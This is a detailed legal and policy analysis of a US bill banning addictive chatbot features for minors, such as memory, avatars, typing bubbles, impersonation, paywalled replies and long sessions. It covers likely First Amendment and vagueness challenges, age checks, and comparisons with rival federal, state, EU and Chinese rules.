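Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national authority. The authority checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can protect the data. It then sends the request to the platform and decides how the researchers will get access, which can be through a secure system. With these controls in place, the data may include personal information that Balint's bill would require a company to remove. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would expose trade secrets or serious security weaknesses.

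The European scheme is open to many more researchers, since they don't need a grant from a particular programme. Under Balint's bill, only the universities that shared the $3 million could demand company data. The European fines can also be much larger, at up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

Balint's scheme covers far more companies than the European rule, which applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A stand-alone companion app doesn't clearly fit either category. Under Balint's bill, researchers could ask for data from small companion apps, which may well have the most dependent users.

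### Banning first and studying later

The task force that would interpret this research has twelve fixed places, six for federal officials and six for outside experts. The experts may not be political appointees, and the clinicians among them need a state licence. The President may also add other agency heads or "a representative of an entity", which could be a chatbot company. The bill doesn't reserve a place for a parent or a teenager, or provide any money for the task force. The group would meet once a year, which is very little for a body meant to advise on products that change every few months.

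None of its advice could come before the ban, because a federal law without a starting date takes effect on enactment. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Gozlon-Peretz v. United States* (1991), according to Justia's summary, and in 1998 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described it as settled. Companies would have some warning while the bill went through Congress, but no grace period after the President signed it.

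If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the ban would start that day and the task force would have to be set up by 30 April. The last year of research funding would end on 30 September 2032. Even if every project had finished by then, the final report would not be due until the end of September 2033, more than six years after the ban began.

The task force could publish recommendations earlier, but the bill only requires it to review research conducted before it "begins making recommendations", so it would have no duty to consider later studies. Waiting for those studies would leave companies without its advice for years.

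In a press release from her office, Rep. Becca Balint said the country needs rules "before more families are forced to suffer the consequences". The strength of this argument for acting first depends on who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Companies gave minors these features without first showing that they were safe, whereas a drug company must run trials before it sells a drug. If Congress waits, children will go on using an untested product. Proof might also never come, because trials that might make children dependent are hard to justify and companies replace their models faster than researchers can publish.

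The argument for waiting is that a mistaken ban would also do harm. Pupils would lose a tutor that keeps track of their mistakes. Some minors would move to foreign apps that don't comply with American law, and some parents would be less watchful because they believed the remaining chatbots were safe. The parental controls that ITIF prefers wouldn't require years of research first.

An immediate ban would also make some of the research harder, because all six features would disappear for all minors on the same day. If teenagers then slept better, researchers could not easily tell which feature's removal had helped, or whether something else that changed that year was the cause. They could still compare people just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays, when the features would become available again. This would be a fairly good test of the effects on 18-year-olds, but researchers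 would learn little from it about 13-year-olds.

The case for acting first is much stronger for some features than others. If an app hides a companion's reply until a 13-year-old pays, the child gets nothing from the lock, so Congress would lose little by banning it at once. Memory has real uses and the evidence against it is weak, so waiting makes more sense there. Congress could introduce the restrictions one at a time, which would let researchers separate their effects. It could also make each ban expire unless lawmakers renewed it after the task force's report. A company that believed its avatars were harmless would then have a good reason to share data that might prove it. The $10 million penalty would matter for companies with damaging data, since they would have a strong reason to hide it.

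## Whether the ban would survive a First Amendment challenge

Chatbot companies would probably sue before facing a $5,000 penalty. A company could sue on the day the bill became law and ask a judge to block enforcement during the case. It would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts would most likely uphold part of the ban. The rule against making minors pay to continue a conversation seems fairly likely to survive, but the ban on impersonating real people would probably fail.

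### Levels of review

Courts apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content, whether that is criticism of the mayor or discussion of the weather. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning a reason of the highest importance, and that no less restrictive law would serve it.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech regardless of its content, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park. Such a law must serve an important government interest and may not restrict substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option available.

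A law about conduct may face neither test, even if it has some effect on speech. For example, a law against racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White applicants only". Courts uphold most laws of this kind if they have a rational basis. The ban's survival therefore depends largely on whether a judge sees a chatbot's features as the company's speech or as parts of a product.

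The bill's seventh finding refers to "commercial freedoms of speech", perhaps because courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech. But commercial speech mainly means advertising, and a chatbot explaining photosynthesis to a subscriber isn't advertising. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit.

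### How much the findings would help

The last two findings in the House bill use the language of strict scrutiny, citing a "compelling" interest and the "only effective means". The drafters evidently expected a constitutional challenge.

Judges would readily accept that the government has a compelling interest in protecting minors. Even the judge who blocked Virginia's time limit on social media recognised such an interest in protecting young people from social media's harms, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media*.

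The claim that a ban is the only effective means would carry much less weight. Courts defer to some of Congress's factual judgements but still check them. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted Congress's predictions about cable television, but Congress had held three years of hearings and the law only had to pass intermediate scrutiny. *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989) is closer to Balint's bill. Congress had banned indecent recorded telephone messages, and the government argued that only a total ban would protect children. The Court struck down the ban because Congress had little evidence that milder measures, such as access codes, would fail.

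Balint's bill has little legislative record behind it. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about chatbots before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, but there is no sign of a hearing on the bill itself. The bill would also fund training for parents and teachers and have the task force recommend other ways to reduce the risk. If any of these measures might work, the ban is not the only effective means. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals ruling on California's addictive-feeds law, the Ninth Circuit named voluntary filters and education for parents and children as less restrictive options.

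*Brown* also sets a high standard of proof. California had banned the sale of violent games to minors, citing studies that linked such games to aggression. The Court objected that nearly all the research showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of cartoons. The British trial showed that relationship-seeking chatbots caused attachment in adults, but attachment is not clear harm. On that evidence, the government would probably lose under strict scrutiny.

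Intermediate scrutiny would be much easier to pass. When the Ninth Circuit reviewed California's requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, it accepted without asking for experimental evidence that the setting "logically serves" their mental health, because teenagers could no longer seek the approval of a worldwide audience.

### Product design or speech

Supporters can argue that the ban is a product safety rule because it regulates only a chatbot's addictive features and leaves a 14-year-old free to ask about abortion, gun control or *Macbeth*. At least one judge has found this kind of argument appealing. During oral argument in the California case, Judge Ryan Nelson, who later wrote the court's opinion, compared addictive algorithms to tobacco and said they "might be actually worse than a carcinogen", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social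 Media Access Law*.

The 2025 order in Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death also helps supporters, though less than they sometimes suggest. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output and its users' right to receive it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. But she let the company rely on its users' rights, and the parties settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

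Juries have accepted similar arguments about social media, as in the New Mexico verdict against Meta. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury also found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing platforms that had harmed a young woman. Both juries applied existing laws to evidence about what the companies had done. Balint's bill would forbid features in advance, without proof that they had harmed anyone, and the verdicts do not establish that Congress can do that.

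In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of social media cases, ruled on the claims feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time. But she held that the First Amendment barred a claim about how often platforms sent notifications of their own content, because the platforms would have had to change when and how much they published.

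The opposing argument starts with *Brown*, where the Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. It also held that the government has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed", a line quoted in MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*. A chatbot's conversation communicates ideas at least as plainly as a game does.

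Chatbot users have First Amendment rights, even if the software has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, not on those of the foreign publisher. A teenager could similarly claim a right to receive a chatbot's output.

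Both sides can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, but left open whether this applies to an algorithm that only responds to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice people had delegated to AI would be expressive. The Ninth Circuit concluded that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. It declined to go further on AI, calling it "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

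To prove that a company designed a character to mimic a person, the Attorney General might produce the writers' notes on the character's personality and backstory. Under this test, those notes would also be the company's best evidence that the character is a work of expression, like a character in a novel. Meta would have a weaker claim to protection for a model it had trained to maximise continued use, because such a model mostly reflects what keeps users talking. The bill is therefore easier to defend when applied to features built for continued use than to features built for mimicry.

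Courts seem more likely than not to give a chatbot's words some First Amendment protection, because without any, Congress could forbid chatbots to criticise the President. But the buttons and settings around those words may not all be speech.

### How each feature might fare

The California ruling shows how a court might treat the bill's features differently. California barred platforms from showing minors a post's like count. The Ninth Circuit held that a like count conveys a particular message, applied strict scrutiny and found the rule likely unconstitutional. The rule setting minors' accounts to private applied regardless of what they posted, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and let it stand. Each part of Balint's bill would be harder to defend because it gives parents no say, whereas parents could switch off both California settings.

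The rule on payment has the best chance of surviving. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court explained that ordinary price regulation concerns conduct, unlike a rule about how a shop describes its prices. A ban on locking a companion's reply until a 13-year-old pays is close to ordinary price regulation. A company could object that the law makes it give away speech, but it could also end the conversation instead of providing the reply for free.

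It is harder to predict whether the ban on memory would survive. Companies would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. But that law singled out marketing, while Balint's bill applies whatever the conversation is about, so intermediate scrutiny is more likely. The government would then have to explain why the ban needs to cover remembering a pupil's work on Spanish verbs, and why it has no exception for notes about suicide risk. A privacy argument would help, because a company learns a lot about a child through memory, but the bill's findings mention only mental health and public safety.

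Banning typing bubbles could raise a constitutional question similar to the one about like counts, even though the bubbles seem trivial. The bill would let a company display the word "Searching" but not three dots that suggest somebody is typing, so the rule arguably depends on the message. The government's best answer would be that the message is false, since sellers have little constitutional protection when they mislead customers about a product. That argument might work if Congress had banned the bubbles as deceptive, but the findings don't mention deception. A judge could also treat the dots as a minor piece of interface design and uphold the rule without much discussion.

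Avatars are closer to the characters in *Brown*. The government could ask for intermediate scrutiny because the rule applies to every avatar, whatever it looks like. Even under that test, the ban may be too broad, since it restricts a lot of harmless drawing, such as a maths app's owl or the body of a game character. A court could uphold the ban for a virtual girlfriend but not for the owl.

A two-hour cut-off also applies to conversations on every subject. The nearest precedent is a Virginia law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), Judge Patricia Giles blocked Virginia from enforcing the law against members of NetChoice. The trade association, whose members include Google and Meta, has brought most of these cases. Giles held that the state could not keep minors from protected speech until their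 parents overrode a government limit. The federal appeals court in Richmond refused to let Virginia enforce the law during its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*.

Balint's limit differs from Virginia's in ways that help the government. TechFreedom's *Virginia Screen Time Law Is a Substantial Burden on Speech* argues for strict scrutiny because Virginia's law covered social media but not the Washington Post or ESPN. The chatbot limit makes no such distinction among publishers. It is also looser, particularly if a minor can open a new chat as soon as the old one closes. But the government would then struggle to show that the limit protects anyone, and a strict daily limit would be more like Virginia's.

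A reminder to take a break would restrict less speech than the ban, but courts can also block rules that make companies deliver a message. A federal judge blocked Colorado's health warnings for young social media users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

The ban on impersonation is the weakest part of the bill. It depends on what the chatbot says, since a chatbot could answer a class's questions as an invented senator but not as Abraham Lincoln. It would also forbid satire of a living president, although the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a public figure in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Because Congress could choose a narrower rule, the ban would almost certainly fail if applied to a clearly labelled Lincoln chatbot. A ban on imitating a dead child without the family's permission would have a much better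 chance of surviving.

If a court struck down the ban on one feature, the bans on the others could remain. California's law has a clause that preserves the remaining provisions in that case. Balint's bill has no such clause, but federal courts normally presume that Congress would want to keep the rest. A successful challenge by the Lincoln app might therefore remove only one line from the definition.

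### Whether "mimicking human behavior" is too vague

A company could also argue that the ban is too vague, a separate challenge based on the right to due process. A law must give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, and it must not let officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply these requirements more strictly when a law affects speech.

The Ninth Circuit accepted California's term "addictive feed". It noted that the law defined the term by how software selects posts, without relying on the word "addictive", and said that a bare ban on "addictive" algorithms might have been vague. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), which concerned a different California law, the court criticized a phrase about uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. It said that such harm could be anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings, and that a company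 with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction.

An Arkansas law is even closer to Balint's bill. It required platforms to ensure they did not engage in practices "to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in a minor, and its examples included notifications and "engagement with online bots that appear human" (MediaPost, *Arkansas 'Addictive Practices' Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). The state argued in its *Response in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the companies understood addiction well enough, since Facebook and Instagram had announced tools to fight it. Judge Timothy Brooks still found the provision void for vagueness (Goldman, 2026, *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*). Four months earlier, he had blocked another Arkansas law, on designs that cause addiction, eating disorders or suicide, because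 it restricted speech based on its content (MediaPost, *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*).

Balint's definition is better than Arkansas's because a company doesn't have to guess whether a child will become addicted. Most of the examples are concrete. An engineer can tell, for instance, whether an app has an avatar. The purpose of keeping users on the chatbot is also reasonably clear. Proving that a feature has that purpose may be hard, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished a clear rule that produces close cases from a rule with no clear criteria, and only a rule without clear criteria is vague.

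"Mimicking human behavior" is much vaguer. A company could not tell whether it covers a joke, a first name or the word "I". Knowing its own purpose would not help, because a company can intend its chatbot to tell jokes without knowing whether jokes count. The Ninth Circuit found the same flaw in California's data rule. Requiring that a company have reason to know of the harm did not cure the rule's vagueness, because the harm itself was undefined.

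A court might save the phrase by limiting it to cues that falsely suggest the chatbot has a human body or that a person is typing, since judges often prefer a narrow reading to striking down a law. Without such a reading, the phrase is the part of the general definition most likely to fail for vagueness. The words "emotional relationship" are also unclear in some cases, since a tutoring chatbot that consoles a pupil after a bad exam is arguably engaging in one, but they clearly cover a virtual boyfriend.

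### Age checks

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the government's best precedent on age checks. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from minors and the burden on adults was incidental. Most of what a chatbot says to a teenager isn't pornographic, so companies would argue that the case doesn't apply.

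Lower courts have split on First Amendment challenges to state laws on minors' use of social media. A federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's age checks, holding that the law was too broad even if the platforms do harm minors (Bloomberg Law, *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction*, 2025). In June 2026 another judge blocked age checks and parental consent in Nebraska but let the state require a dashboard for parents (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The same month, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, includes a scathing account of that ruling, which Masnick attributes to "moral panic".

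Balint's bill has an advantage over many of these laws, because a company could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the restricted version. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar California rule, which required companies to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. It lifted the block on the rule and told the trial court to consider whether the second option reduced the burden on speech. It also noted evidence that some methods of estimating age require no extra data.

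The choice would be worse for adults under Balint's bill than in California, where they would have gained some privacy. Under the bill, they would lose chatbot memory and avatars. To the extent that those features are speech, companies could cite *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a state limit adults to reading what was fit for children.

Two new cases may clarify the law before Congress considers a similar bill again. NetChoice sued New York over the SAFE for Kids Act in November 2026 (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). It also sued Vermont, Balint's state, over a design code due to take effect at the start of 2027. Vermont requires "proportionate" age assurance. According to Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, the group complains that the state doesn't clearly define this requirement or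 protect companies that choose one method over another. Balint's bill is open to the same complaint because it doesn't define "appropriate age verification technology".

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

EFF makes the broadest case against rules of this kind under the heading "Mandating Design is Regulating Speech". It was writing about a different bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, using its limits on push alerts for teenagers as an example. It argues that such rules interfere with a service's right to decide how to present information and with users' right to receive it. In its view, parents may set rules for their own children, but Congress may not impose one restrictive default on every family. Balint's bill goes further than a default because parents could not turn the features back on.

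The best reply to EFF's heading is that it is too sweeping, because some design rules restrict speech and others don't. California's private-account rule survived, and a court would easily see a locked reply as a way of charging money. EFF also says that federal courts have largely blocked design codes, but the rulings on California's laws are more mixed. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, points out that the Ninth Circuit has mostly rejected NetChoice's attempts to stop two of the state's laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting one of those laws.

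Those victories were narrower than they sound, because the judges often decided only that NetChoice had not proved its case, not that the law was constitutional. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the Ninth Circuit's criticism of NetChoice for bringing sweeping challenges without enough evidence in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). EFF's objection remains strong for the parts of Balint's bill that control how a chatbot talks or whom it may portray.

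### How a challenge would proceed

A company could ask a court to strike down the whole ban (a facial challenge) or only to block its use against the company's own product. *Moody* made facial challenges much harder. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Balint's ban covers homework tutors, virtual boyfriends, talking dolls and shop assistants, so a trade association would need evidence about all of them. NetChoice failed to provide such evidence about feeds when it challenged California's law, and TikTok and other companies then sued on their own behalf, Bloomberg Government reported. The maker of a Lincoln app would have a far simpler case if it challenged the ban only as applied to that app.

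No court appears to have ruled yet on a state law about companion chatbots. The nearest case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, and *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) described the suit as a potential test of how far states can regulate AI. In September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. Fake nudes of real people also do much more obvious harm than a typing bubble, so the ruling offers little guidance on Balint's bill beyond suggesting that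 waiting to sue could hurt a chatbot company's case.

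## How other bills and laws treat the same features

Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. By June, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws*. The main federal alternatives to Balint's bill also aim to protect minors, but they use different methods. One bans a different list of features, one gives parents control, one keeps minors off companion chatbots, and one mostly requires warnings.

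### A different list of banned features

Senator Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (S. 4199) is the most similar to the Addictive Design Act. Markey's bill restricts two of Balint's six examples, typing bubbles and memory. It also bans push notifications, badges, rewards for frequent use and unprompted chatbot messages, none of which Balint lists. It has no rule on avatars, impersonation, payment or conversation length.

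Under Markey's bill, a company's reason for building a feature doesn't matter. A tutoring chatbot would have to remove its three dots even if they only signal an eight-second wait, because the bill bans typing bubbles as an imitation of human contact. The ban applies only if the company knows the user is a minor, or has enough evidence that a reasonable person would have known, and the company doesn't have to check anyone's age. Under Balint's bill, a company can argue about its purpose in building a feature, but it has no defence if it honestly mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

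Flat bans are easier to enforce, but they also ban harmless things. Markey's bill forbids every notification to a known minor except the notice that the chatbot is an AI, so a 17-year-old who gave a coding tool a long task would get no alert when it finished. Another clause forbids a chatbot to produce output without input from the user, and adds "or any form of solicitation of engagement". This could mean only that a chatbot must wait for the user to write first, or it could ban any attempt to solicit engagement. The second reading would cover a companion chatbot that begs a girl to stay, but also a tutor that ends an explanation with "Do you want to try one yourself?"

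The memory rule is more precise. A chatbot may use a minor's personal data only from the current session, which ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever comes first. If a girl tells a chatbot at 6:00 on Monday evening that she is dreading Thursday's chemistry test and sends nothing more, the session ends at 6:00 on Tuesday morning, and the chatbot can no longer use what she told it. A parent could choose longer periods, up to 30 days in total, but only through a separate setting that explains the risks and is off by default.

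Markey's rule is stricter than Balint's about reopened chats. His definition of personal data includes anything a user types that is linked to her account, which probably covers a draft essay. If she reopened last week's chat to continue the essay, the chatbot could not use the draft unless she pasted it in again. Under Balint's bill, the company could argue that the reopened chat was still the same conversation.

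Markey's bill also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI could use its safety notes. One section lets a company process what a minor has typed in order to address a risk of harm, but another bars data from an earlier session from affecting the chatbot's answers. The company could probably use a warning sign from one session to alert a human reviewer, but perhaps not to make the chatbot more careful in a later session.

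Some of these details may have changed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists four further amendments to the bill, one from Ted Cruz and three from fellow Republicans Ted Budd and Cynthia Lummis. Cruz wanted to let parents choose longer memory, so the 30-day limit may have changed.

Markey's bill is much stronger than Balint's on enforcement and research. The FTC, state attorneys general and parents could all sue, and parents could win punitive damages. The bill authorizes $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030, or $200 million in all, for an existing federal research programme on technology and children, which it would expand to cover chatbots. Balint's research grants total $3 million, but all of that would go to work on chatbots.

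### Parents in charge

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), from Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, would leave most decisions about features to families. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents oversee and control a child's use, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and settings would default to the most protective level. If a minor with a family account seemed suicidal, the company would have to tell the parents.

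This approach would suit a family that wants a Spanish tutoring chatbot to remember which verbs their daughter gets wrong. It also has a much broader coalition than Balint's bill, including groups that rarely campaign for the same things, such as the American Federation of Teachers and the lobbying arm of Concerned Women for America.

*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) states EFF's objection in its title. A parent who is happy for a 17-year-old to use a chatbot unsupervised would still have to go through the consent process. The requirement is worst for teenagers whose trouble is at home. A boy who is afraid of his father might need his father's permission to ask a chatbot for advice, and the father could be sent an alert about the boy's state of mind. An exception for such cases would be hard to write, because the company would have to work out from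 a chat whether a parent was dangerous.

The CHATBOT Act also depends on companies knowing which users are minors, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 gets no family account and his parents get no alert.

### Keeping minors away from companions

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), better known as the GUARD Act (S. 3062), would ban AI companions for minors outright. The bill comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. When the Senate Judiciary Committee reported it on 11 May 2026, it had 19 cosponsors, including Peter Welch of Vermont, Balint's home state.

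The committee rewrote the bill before sending it on, and the changes show how hard it is to define a companion. The original covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction, which is a purpose test much like Balint's. The new version looks at behaviour. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in either of two ways:

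- It persistently expresses affection or attachment, or engages with the user's emotional disclosures.
- It keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Under this definition, the Attorney General wouldn't need internal emails to show that a virtual boyfriend is a companion. A homework helper could legally have a typing bubble or an avatar.

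The definition could still cover ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents say it became their son's closest confidant, and a chatbot that responds warmly to months of confessions is arguably simulating an emotional interaction. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to keep minors off ChatGPT or stop it from responding that way. The bill exempts bots that give limited replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose, so most stores' chatbots would be exempt.

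The GUARD Act would require age checks. When it took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion chatbot account until the user proved they were an adult. The original bill required this for all chatbots, but the committee limited it to companion chatbots. A birth date typed into a form would not be enough, but companies could rely on a credit card or an app store account if it was linked to verified identification.

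The GUARD Act is more lenient than Balint's bill about mistakes over a user's age. A company must block a user if its age check "determines" that he is a minor, so a company that ran a reasonable check would probably not break the law if a 17-year-old passed as an adult. A company that ran no check would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation, and the act has no rule that combines related events into one violation. If each minor counted separately, a company that let in 1,000 of them could owe $250 million.

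Some states have taken a middle course by banning manipulative behaviour by companion chatbots. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) describes a proposal to forbid "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. By June, Washington was one of 11 states with a chatbot law. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* lists New York's S 9051 and California's SB 1119 as proposals to extend those states' existing laws to emotionally manipulative design. In October, New York's governor signed a law against "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots with minors.

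### Warnings and reminders

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), is the only one of these federal measures to have passed either chamber, and it bans none of Balint's six features. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

The full text in the Congressional Record (2026) includes a short section on chatbots. A chatbot would have to tell a minor that it is an AI, both at the first interaction and whenever the minor asked. It could not claim to be a licensed professional, and it would have to provide crisis hotline details if the minor brought up suicide. After three hours of continuous use, it would have to advise a break, though the minor could ignore the advice.

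The bill defines a minor as someone under 17, while the others set the limit at under 18. A company has duties towards users it knows, or should have known, are under 17.

The KIDS Act does restrict addictive design elsewhere. It defines a "design feature" as anything that encourages minors to spend more time on a platform, including notifications, badges and rewards for frequent use. But those rules apply to platforms whose primary purpose is sharing content between users and that let users find and follow one another. That description fits Instagram but not ChatGPT. Character.AI is a harder case because its users publish characters for others, though most presumably come to chat.

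The bill would also have the National Institutes of Health follow minors for four years to study the risks and benefits of chatbots for their mental health. The report is due within four years of enactment, which leaves no time to start the study or write it up. The study would still follow the same children for years, which Balint's grant programme doesn't guarantee.

California's SB 243, by Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, already requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, as Governing explained shortly before the governor's decision on the bill. Companies must also take steps to prevent content about suicide and refer users who mention it to a crisis service. The law took effect in January 2026. An early draft would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed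 this and other provisions, and the bill lost some supporters. In September 2026, the state went further with new laws that limit chatbot sessions, CalMatters reported.

### Rules for all ages and rules abroad

The People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) would impose duties on companies for users of every age. It has almost the same name as the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model for state lawmakers that EPIC published. The model bill's introduction calls chatbots products and stresses that the bill "does not outlaw chatbots". A rule for all ages removes the need for age checks and would protect a 19-year-old who is as lonely as he was at 17. But it also restricts what adults may choose, so it needs better evidence of harm than a rule for children does.

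The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, whatever the user's age. The ban covers AI that distorts people's behaviour by using manipulative techniques or exploiting weaknesses due to age, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because either the system's purpose or its effect can count, the regulator doesn't have to prove what a company intended. But it must show that significant harm has occurred or is likely, which would be very difficult for a typing bubble.

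On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed another law, also called the KIDS Act, that would cover both companion and general-purpose chatbots. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on it, which usually takes well over a year.

China's internet regulator came closest to Balint's purpose test in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft would prohibit companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. The draft would also prohibit companies from obstructing users who want to leave, which directly addresses the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

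But the draft also expected companies to assess users' emotions and step in when someone seemed dependent. That might help a teenager in trouble, but it would also mean constant psychological monitoring. Markey's bill would forbid much of this in the United States because it bans profiling a minor's personality and behaviour.

### The measures side by side

The table compares Balint's bill with three of its federal rivals and California's SB 243.

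| | Addictive Design Act | Youth AI Privacy Act | GUARD Act | KIDS Act (chatbot rules) | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users under 18 of any unscripted chatbot | Users under 18 of any chatbot | Users under 18 of companions | Users under 17 of consumer chatbots | All users of companions, with extra rules for minors |
| Features | Six examples and a general definition | Memory, typing bubbles, notifications, rewards, badges, unprompted messages | The whole companion | No feature banned; break advice after 3 hours | No feature banned; reminder every 3 hours |
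| Main test | The feature's purpose | Whether the company knew the user's age | The result of an age check | Whether the company knew or should have known the user's age | Whether the company knew the user was a minor |
| Who enforces | U.S. Attorney General | FTC, states, parents | U.S. Attorney General; states for injunctions only | FTC, states | Injured users |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, related events merged | FTC penalties of over $50,000 per violation; damages | Up to $250,000 per violation | FTC penalties of over $50,000 per violation; damages | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
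| Status in December 2026 | In House committees | Through Senate committee | Through Senate committee | Passed the House | In force |

The GUARD Act would hurt a companion app with a million young users the most, because it would ban all of those users from the app. Balint's bill or Markey's would probably cause more trouble than the GUARD Act for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because of their provisions on memory. The KIDS Act would require little of either product.

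### Preemption

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. This is called preemption. Congress can say in a law that the law replaces state rules on the subject. If it doesn't, a court can still find that Congress regulated the field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. A court can also set aside a particular state rule because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state rule interferes with what Congress was trying to do.

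H.R. 9948 has no clause on state law. Most state chatbot laws would stay in force, because courts usually presume that Congress doesn't mean to override state health and safety rules unless it makes that clear. The bill's findings also mention state laws already in force without criticising them.

The known state rules also don't seem to clash with the bill. If California requires a reminder after three hours and the federal limit ends the conversation after two, a company can obey both. If a state lets parents turn memory on, the federal ban would override that permission in practice, but a company would break no state law by leaving memory off. A conflict would arise if a state required companies to keep age-check records for a year for auditors to inspect, because Balint's bill requires deletion within 24 hours. In that case, the federal rule would override the state's.

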